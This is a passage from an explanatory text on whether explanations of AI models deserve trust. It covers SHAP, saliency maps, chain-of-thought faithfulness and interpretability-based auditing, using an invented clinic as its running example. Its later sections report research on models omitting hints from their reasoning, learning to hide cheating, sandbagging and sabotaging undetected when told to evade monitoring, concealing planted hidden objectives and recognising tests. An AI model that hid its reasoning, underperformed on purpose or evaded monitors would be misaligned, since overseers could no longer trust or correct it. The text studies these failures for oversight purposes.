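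These figures are easy to misread. Width has a credit of 20 points, but without that fact the model's prediction would fall by 30 points, from 60% to 30%. The credit is an average over situations, most of which differ from the patient's own. Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP replaces a missing fact with values from other patients, and using a different set of patients can change the credits. With ten inputs there are more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the software usually has to estimate the average.

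### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* colours each pixel of an image by its importance. The simplest kind shows the *gradient*, which is how much the model's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If two pixels had brightness *x*₁ and *x*₂ and the score were 3*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, the gradient would be 3 for the first pixel and 0.5 for the second. In a neural network, the gradient differs from photograph to photograph and describes only very small changes. Among the many variants, SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image to get a cleaner map. GradCAM uses the network's last layer of image features, which gives a coarser map.

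Other methods explain a prediction without scoring the parts of the input. *Example-based* methods show the training cases that most influenced the prediction. *Counterfactual* explanations describe a small change to the input that would have led to a different answer, such as how much more income a rejected applicant would have needed to get the loan.

### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran the best-known experiment on whether explanations can help people distrust a bad model. They deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, it labelled any animal in front of snow as a wolf.

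They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were right, but the model had mistaken one husky in snow for a wolf and one wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the model and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow.

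| Students who | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible basis for its answers | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

After seeing the explanations, most of the students correctly identified the fault, and most of those who had trusted the model stopped doing so. But no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The experiment also didn't include a good model, so the results could be the same if explanations simply made people suspicious of every model.

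Another experiment in the paper avoids this second problem, because participants had to choose between a better and a worse model. Both sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One had a test accuracy of 94.0%, but it relied on accidental features such as the word "Posting" in message headers, which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. The researchers had removed many such features from the other, which scored 88.6%. On web pages about the same subjects, the first model scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so anyone who went by the test scores would have chosen the worse model. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of a few predictions from each model and were good at choosing the better one.

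### Is the explanation true to the model?

If a saliency map explains what a model has learned, it should change when the model has learned something else. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned was left. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7, and trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels. That network was right about more than 95% of its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

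Simple gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the calculation, gave almost the same map for a network with random weights as for the trained one. Several other methods gave ambiguous results. Many pixels in their maps switched from counting for the answer to counting against it, but the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible. Someone judging by eye could have accepted a map from a network trained on random labels as a sensible explanation. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed.

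Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a model. Its output looked very much like some of the saliency maps, which may be why the faulty maps had seemed convincing. The outline of a bird looks like a good reason for the answer "bird", even if it has nothing to do with how the network reached it.

A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), found that the results depend on the images used in the test. It used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these pictures because it highlighted the right object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a random one. In a picture with one object on a plain background, a good explanation may look much the same as an outline of the object. The check is therefore weaker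 evidence against particular methods than it first appeared. Passing it is also only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the model and still misrepresent it, and researchers usually have no correct map to compare it with.

The clinic could ask its developer to run the mapping software on an untrained copy of the classifier, using photographs that show a ruler or a second mole as well as the lesion. If the maps looked the same as those from the trained classifier, the doctors would learn nothing about the classifier from them.

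### Faults that nobody is looking for

The students in the wolf experiment could see snow in the photographs and recognise it as irrelevant. In practice, people may not know what the fault is. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation in this situation. They planted shortcuts in the training data for models that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a slight blur in the background.

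To confirm that a model relied on a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the model had put in other categories and counted how many switched to the shortcut's category. They called a model flawed if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut. This is the same kind of test as drawing on harmless moles to see whether the clinic's classifier reacts to ink. It requires no explanation of the model, but the tester must already have thought of ink as a possible shortcut.

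When an image contained the tag, the saliency maps for flawed models highlighted it. Without the tag, the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong, and no method reliably exposed the blur. The maps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For bone age, the maps of flawed models scored 0.65 to 0.81, while the maps of normal models, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. A radiologist who saw the tag highlighted could easily have blamed a model that wasn't using it.

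The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a model, and some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
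|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence of concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that participants without a warning never clearly rejected a flawed model. Participants with a warning did so only when they saw concept influence, which measures how much a prediction depends on a predefined idea such as "stripes". The table is slightly more encouraging. Without explanations, unwarned participants rated both models 4, but with two of the three kinds of explanation, they rated the flawed model a point lower. The explanations may therefore have made people doubtful, but not enough to reject the model.

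*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on the same scale and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. However, a difference that software can measure may be too subtle for a person to notice.

### Explanations built to mislead

A supplier who wants to sell a bad model has a motive to make its explanations look good. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and tested whether explanations could lead experts in law and criminal justice to trust it. The model consisted of readable rules, so they could also show the experts the model itself. The experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when they saw an explanation that left out race and gender and mentioned previous jail terms and missed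 court dates than when they saw the actual rules.

Developers often judge an explanation by its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be misleading. For example, if a district contains all the members of an ethnic group and nobody else, a rule that refers to the district will make the same predictions as a rule that refers to the group, so comparing predictions can't show which rule the model uses.

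*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a classifier that makes racially biased predictions about real people but whose LIME and SHAP explanations look innocuous. An auditor could still detect the bias by comparing the predictions across racial groups, so the explanations cannot replace that comparison.

Explanations can also mislead when everyone is honest, because one feature can be mistaken for another that is correlated with it. If race and age are correlated in the data, a model that depends on age may appear to depend on race, or the reverse.

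### Do people make better decisions?

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when a model explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help. The model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

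When a model is that good, an explanation can improve people's decisions just by making them accept more of the model's answers. Dr Blake would likewise make better decisions by copying Dr Avery, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as the average person. They had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighting on the most influential words in a review or a written argument for a logic question. Some of the explanations came from human experts.

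People working with the model did better than people or the model alone on every task. But showing people explanations did not significantly improve their performance compared with showing them the confidence figure. Explanations often made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

A pilot study with 150 people suggests one reason. When the software highlighted only the words that supported its answer, participants could stop reading at a favourable first sentence and miss a negative ending. Highlighting the evidence for both answers reduced this effect. Bansal and colleagues then tried highlighting both sides only when the model was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

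Medical training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In 2023, Jabbour and co-authors tested clinicians on descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with advice from models that were sometimes deliberately biased. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, report that biased advice with explanations lowered the 457 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias and were not enough to protect them from the bad advice. The figure doesn't show whether the explanations made matters worse, because it combines their effect with that of the advice.

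*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a study of professional fraud analysts, run with their employer, the financial technology company Feedzai. The analysts reviewed real online purchases whose outcomes were already known. The researchers compared the decisions analysts made with the model's score alone to those they made with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third program, Tree Interpreter. None of the three programs improved the decisions. The analysts were experts doing their usual work, so inexperience can't explain the result.

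Chen and Talwalkar also describe a task that imitates how conference organisers match research papers with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlighting from standard explanation methods believed it was helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. In one example, SHAP failed to highlight a phrase about rising river levels, the one detail that distinguished the right document from the others. The researchers then highlighted similar passages in the two documents, and participants did better than with the scores alone. This highlighting gave people information about the decision they had to make, rather than an explanation of the model.

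### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent justification for almost any prediction. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, tested whether such text helps. They recruited 134 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and 150 to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Each participant judged 15 cases with advice from a model that was right 76% of the time about income and 62% about reoffending. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might have contributed to the advice. One group saw no analyses, another saw them one at a time, and a third saw them all at once.

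The analyses made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance on either task. This is not surprising, because GPT-4 had no access to the workings of the model it was writing about and had to argue for the model's advice whether the advice was right or wrong. Li and colleagues told it to explain how each feature could support the model's prediction, and that the study's aim was "enhancing human trust in AI system advice". They call the text an interpretation or justification and don't claim that it reveals the model's true reasons.

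In a second experiment, the researchers used software to select which analyses participants saw. The software first combined the model's advice with an estimate of what a person would have decided alone, which usually gave a better answer than either. It then showed participants the analyses most likely to move them towards that answer. Participants became significantly more accurate and relied less on wrong advice. But the improvement depended on the combined answer as much as on the participants' own judgment. If the combined answer was wrong, the same method would push people towards the mistake.

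### Why an explanation reassures

The most likely reason for these results is that people treat the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence. This makes sense with human experts, because those who can explain a decision usually understand it better than those who can't. An explanation program doesn't provide the same evidence, because it produces a map or a list of weights for every answer, including the wrong ones.

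Suppose the clinic finds that the red area covers the lesion in 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, seeing red on the lesion raises the chance that its answer is right to only 90.5%, while seeing red elsewhere lowers it to about 82%. A doctor who sees a strange map therefore has a reason to look again, but learns almost nothing from a sensible one, although it is likely to feel reassuring. To find out how informative its own maps are, the clinic would have to count how often the red area covers the lesion in right and wrong answers, using cases with known results.

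Kaur and colleagues observed this kind of reassurance among 11 data scientists. They gave the participants census records, a model that predicted income from those records, and charts of how the model worked, some from SHAP and others from a readable additive model. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the charts showed a sudden jump in income at that age. Only four participants noticed a problem with the jump. One saw it, couldn't account for it, and concluded that it "makes sense". On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six issues in the exercise, but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

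In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so the content of the charts had some effect on them. But they rated the model about as ready for use as the other participants did. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably. Some relied on the software's reputation, like the earlier participant who said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". More experienced data scientists were less likely to accept the nonsensical charts.

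The 2022 seminar used the term *trust junk* for design that raises trust without any real connection to the model, and Wall, Matzen and colleagues develop the idea in *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*. The name comes from "chart junk", decoration that distorts a graph or distracts from it. Their review of 65 papers found nine common claims about what makes people trust AI, including explanations, attractive graphics and recommendations from colleagues. Any of these can raise trust in a bad model as well as a good one. They also mention an experiment in which explanations with no information raised trust as much as real ones did.

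The test with random weights can detect trust junk. If a map stays the same after someone has destroyed everything the network learned, it can't contain information about what the network learned. A map that passes the test can still be trust junk for a user who doesn't understand it well enough to notice when it changes. Designers can also create trust junk unintentionally. Villavicencio and colleagues meant their red shading as a warning, but it increased agreement with the model.

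### A critique from 2026 and the case for debugging

Afroogh and colleagues argue that researchers should stop trying to earn users' trust with post-hoc explanations. Their main argument is that an explanation of everything a large network does would be as complicated as the network, so users couldn't follow it, while a simple explanation has to omit or misstate things, and users can't tell where. They add that simplified explanations tend to be least accurate near the point where the model switches from one answer to another, which is where people most need help. They propose that experts instead test models and certify the ones that work. They compare this to the painkiller acetaminophen, which doctors used safely for decades based on clinical trials, without fully understanding how it worked.

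Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted the first half of the dilemma in 2016, agreeing that no explanation can be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They asked only that an explanation be accurate near the case in question. An explanation can leave out most of what a network does and still correctly show that the network is using the ruler. The second half is harder to answer, because a doctor who sees a sensible explanation cannot tell whether it has left out the ruler.

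Afroogh and colleagues criticize only explanations for end users and accept that the same methods help developers look for bugs. The discussion-group experiment suggests why. After showing that people could choose the better classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues asked other online workers to repair the worse one. The workers looked at explanations of ten predictions at a time and marked words that had nothing to do with religion. The researchers deleted those words, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice. Repairing each classifier took less than 11 minutes of people's time, and on average the classifiers became much more accurate on the separate set of web pages.

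These workers had several advantages over a doctor with a single patient. They already knew which words were irrelevant, and they saw many predictions, so a recurring fault was easier to spot. They could also act on what they found, and the researchers could check the result on new data, which could reveal whether a worker had deleted a useful word by mistake. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had some of the same advantages and still overlooked most of the planted faults, so access to an explanation and the skill to act on it are not always enough. It also helps to suspect a specific fault. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible shortcut to compute explanations for images that contain it, and for the answer it would favour.

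A doctor at the clinic who sees the ruler highlighted in one photograph can't repair the classifier, and the highlighting may be a false alarm. But the doctors could collect such photographs and send them to the developer, who could cover the rulers, run the classifier again and count how many of its answers changed.

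## Written reasoning and internal evidence from language models

A language model can explain its answers in writing, without a program like LIME. Developers now train many models to write out a series of steps, known as the *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps read like the notes of a person working through the problem.

People have more reason to rely on a language model's written reasoning than on a saliency map, because other evidence about the model is harder to get. The invented clinic could test its classifier on 200 photographs because the classifier had one task with two possible answers. Suppose the clinic also buys a language model to summarise records, draft letters and answer doctors' questions. No single accuracy figure covers all three tasks, and a high score on medical exam questions is weak evidence of how good the letters will be. A doctor who receives an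 answer will therefore be tempted to judge it by whether the reasoning makes sense.

Reading a model's written reasoning is a good check only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer. Faithful reasoning can still be wrong, but a knowledgeable reader may spot the mistake. Unfaithful reasoning is harder to check. A model might choose a diagnosis because the referring doctor hinted at it, then write a textbook argument for it, and the reader would find nothing to object to.

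### The hint test

Nobody can look up a network's real reasons and compare them with the text. Researchers therefore plant a reason and check whether the text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the procedure. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the model's answer, then asks it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should acknowledge it. The result is

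faithfulness rate = switches with reasoning that acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted option.

Suppose the clinic gives its language model 100 invented case notes, each with and without a line stating a colleague's opinion. Twenty answers switch to the colleague's view when the line is included, and the reasoning mentions the colleague in eight of them, or 40%. In the other 12, a doctor would read a medical argument for an answer that the model gave only because of the colleague's remark.

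Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* used six kinds of hint to test whether two models' written reasoning acknowledged the hints that changed their answers. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so detail is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

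Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, some of them released in early 2026. Five kinds of written hint changed the models' answers 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted it poorly. Young counted acknowledgments in two ways. In one, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, Young first searched for telltale words, then used a panel of three language models for the remaining cases.

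| What the hint offered | Switches | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data tags | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

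The two methods differ by more than 40 points for the professor's opinion. A word search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning then argues for the answer on other grounds. Faithfulness rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The higher rates in 2026 are not good evidence that models have become more faithful.

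Someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, though the gap may also arise because final answers are much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

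One weakness of the test is that a model may change its answer for an unrelated reason and land on the hinted option by chance. The test then counts the model's reasoning as unfaithful because it doesn't mention the hint. OpenAI researchers found a similar problem in their own tests. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how they now run each problem many times with and without the intervention, use some of the runs to pick out problems where it has a real effect, and score the model on the remaining runs. The clinic could more simply run each case note twice without the colleague's opinion to see how often the answers change anyway.

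*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) identifies the other weakness, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion, given as a hint, might lead a model to reconsider option C and write down arguments that determine its answer. The text would then omit what prompted the arguments but include the arguments themselves. This distinction may not matter to a patient harmed by the answer, but it should matter to a researcher who wants to know whether the written steps affect the answer.

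### What readers do with the reasoning

The reasoning that a language model writes beside its answer can be good for one purpose and poor for another. Users who read it treat it as an argument for accepting the answer, while examiners who search it for signs of cheating treat it as evidence about the model.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied users who could not check the answers themselves. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates and gave them science and mathematics problems from a very difficult Indian entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

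| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| The full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full chain of thought accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw none, and accepted many more of the right ones. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments on both sides, which produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers.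 But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so two groups would have to differ by roughly 14 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and no two groups differed by that much.

More worryingly, participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought. Yet a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written those arguments afterwards, so they had no connection with how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers. Participants accepted 87% of the answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged the answers correctly less often when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). An unconvincing chain of thought may be more useful to a reader than a convincing one, much as a strange saliency map is more useful than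 a sensible one.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice faults in a model's reasoning. They showed 800 people one example each, in which a model judged whether the behaviour in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants reported an error in 69% of the examples with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound examples, so even the 39% includes some false alarms.

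The most common complaint about chains of thought is that they leave out hints the model used, and missing steps like these are the kind of error people are worst at noticing. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most frequent error in unedited reasoning from six models. Confident wording cut the odds that a participant would report an error by about 40%, without changing how much people agreed with the model or said they trusted it. The study asked every participant whether the reasoning contained an error, a reminder that ordinary users don't get.

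*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that, for everyday factual questions, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

### Reasoning as evidence for an examiner

An examiner can use a chain of thought that isn't completely faithful. Guan and colleagues call reasoning *monitorable* if a reader can use it to predict a particular fact about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a task. This requires the relevant information to be in the text and the reader to understand it. Their example is a model that does a long multiplication and leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4, which any reader can supply.

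OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring only its actions and outputs. An admission in the reasoning, such as a plan to fake a test result, is strong evidence of misbehaviour because it has few innocent explanations. The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence of good behaviour, and its strength depends on how often the model admits misbehaviour. Suppose one answer in ten follows a hint, and the reasoning admits this 40% of the time. An answer with no such admission still has about a 6% chance of having followed a hint. With an admission rate of 90%, the chance would be about 1%.

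Developers can accidentally lower the admission rate. If they penalise a model for writing about cheating, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI therefore tries not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Even so, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for a model released in September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra has more control over what appears in its reasoning and includes less incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

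Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide, and in its other tests the new model broke safety restrictions less often than the old one. Still, an examiner learns less from a clean chain of thought when it comes from the newer model. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the written reasoning. Anthropic gave another reason in its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5. When it analyzed the model's internals, it found signs that the model was treating situations as tests, sometimes without saying so.

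### Evidence from inside the network

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Everything that affects the next word has to pass through them, including anything the model doesn't write down, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean.

A *probe* is a small formula that reads one property from the activations. Researchers record activations while the model processes examples that they have already labelled, such as honest and dishonest statements. They then fit weights so that the score

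*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

is high for dishonest statements and low for honest ones, where each *a* is one of the activations. On new text, a high score is a warning. A probe can only look for a property that somebody thought of and had examples of, and like any model it may have learned a shortcut.

*Learned features* are recurring patterns that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds in a model's activations without researchers choosing a property first. The network learns a large collection of these patterns and describes each activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then look at the texts in which a pattern is strongest and name it, for example "government regulation". The name is their interpretation, and it can be too broad or wrong.

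Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a language model's activations into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In a simulation where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, one description read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had written nothing like this. Accurate reconstruction shows that a description carries information about the activation, but individual sentences in it can still be false, and some descriptions mention phrases that never appeared in the conversation.

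### Auditing games

To test whether such tools help, researchers hide a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well in training without doing what the trainers wanted. The objective led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective.

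That success doesn't show how much internal evidence adds by itself. Anthropic later explained that the internal tools that could win this game worked by helping an auditor trace the odd habits back to the training data. The people who most need an audit, such as a hospital buying a model, rarely have that data, and a fault may not come from any identifiable part of it. So Anthropic repeated the game without the training data. Auditors who could read activations as sentences still usually failed, but they found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools.

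In a broader comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings of texts for the suspect model to continue, and did not look inside the suspect model.

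Internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. With the stronger kind, internal tools made the investigator slightly worse on average. In one case, sparse autoencoder features about government regulation helped the investigator discover a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But two tools that worked only through the model's text led to the same discovery in 15 of 16 attempts.

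The investigator also failed to use helpful evidence about one model, whose hidden fault was writing programs that only passed the tests. The model's features pointed to programming competitions, but the investigator saw them and asked general questions about puzzles. Similarly, the data scientists saw a jump in income at age 38 and explained it away.

False alarms are the other danger. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked auditors which of five models were deliberately hiding their abilities. In the first round, the auditors were right about only one of the five, and they accused all three harmless models. Probes for deception correctly pointed to one of the guilty models, but they also reacted to harmless models with unusual behavior. The auditors struggled to calibrate and validate the probes, so they didn't know which results to trust.

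*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) is the most recent of these studies and the closest to clinical use. It gave each medical language model one of three planted biases: favouring rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor could question a model, read its reasoning and use three internal tools. All three tools helped the auditor identify the racial bias, but one, which pushes the model's activations in an "honest" direction, made the auditor's conclusions about the age bias less accurate. When a model's written reasoning openly used the bias, the auditor usually found the bias without internal tools.

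Wang and colleagues also question what such games measure. Planting a fault can damage a model in other ways, for example by making it repeat itself in conversation. They found that this damage was related to how well some tools worked, though not always in the same direction. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it if they kept more of their medical knowledge, while models with the gender bias revealed less if they kept more of their conversational ability. A tool's success on a model with a planted fault is therefore uncertain evidence that it would work on a model that picked up a fault by accident.

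### Who can use internal evidence

The clinic's doctors can read a model's chain of thought themselves, but they have to rely on an expert's conclusions about its activations. Anyone with the skill can examine a model whose weights are public, but for most leading commercial models, only the developer and the outsiders it admits can do so. Anthropic's method also generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, which makes it impractical for checking long conversations in full. Internal evidence is therefore mainly useful for deciding whether to adopt a model. Anthropic, for example, used its method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them.

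The doctors then have to trust the examiner, who may have an interest in the result or share the model's blind spots. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, points out that the evaluators in that model's safety assessment were largely models from the same family. Such evaluators may agree with each other because they share assumptions.

### When a reading deserves belief

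A probe is also a data-driven model, so a careful buyer would ask the examiner for the probe's track record. That record should include false alarms and cover statements from sources not used to fit the probe. If deceptive answers are rare, most of the probe's warnings may be false, as with mammograms and sepsis alerts.

The examiner should also show that the probe doesn't give a positive result when what it is meant to detect is absent. Taylor and colleagues' experience suggests trying it on harmless models with strange habits. Anthropic made a comparison of this kind. In a test that gave a model chances to destroy files while programming, descriptions of its activations suggested in 16% of cases that it was treating the situation as a test, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. If the two figures had been similar, the descriptions would have been useless for telling tests from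 ordinary use.

Another check is to change the model's activations. If a feature represents a patient's race, weakening it should change the answers that depend on race and leave other answers unchanged. That result is stronger evidence than finding that the feature becomes active when a record mentions race, but changing activations can also create false evidence. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments, models pushed towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have.

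Descriptions of a model's activations are most convincing when they lead to something a person can verify by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and descriptions of its activations helped researchers find the training data responsible. After finding the data, the researchers no longer had to rely on the descriptions alone.

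## Questioning a model and checking its answers

The doctors at the invented clinic can run the lesion classifier on any photograph they like and compare its answers with other evidence, even though they can't read a network's activations. They then no longer depend only on the evidence the developer chose to supply, but these checks take time, and the results can be hard to interpret.

### Changing the input

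A *what-if tool* lets a person change part of a case and see how the prediction changes. If the model uses a table of facts, the tool might have a slider for each one, so that a doctor could raise a patient's age by ten years and watch the predicted risk. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues, 2020) asked 27 people who worked with machine learning how visual tools could increase trust in a model, and most gave what-if exploration the highest possible score. There is much less evidence that such tools work. A later review, *Visual Analytics for Explainable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Chatzimparmpas, 2025), covers 542 papers on visual tools, 87 of which support what-if questions. In 196 of the 542 papers, the researchers did not evaluate their tool.

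Suppose the invented clinic's classifier calls a lesion harmless, and a doctor tests the answer by editing the photograph.

| Invented change to the photograph | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| None | Harmless, 91% |
| Turned by 90 degrees | Harmless, 90% |
| Slightly brighter | Harmless, 83% |
| Slightly blurred | Suspicious, 64% |

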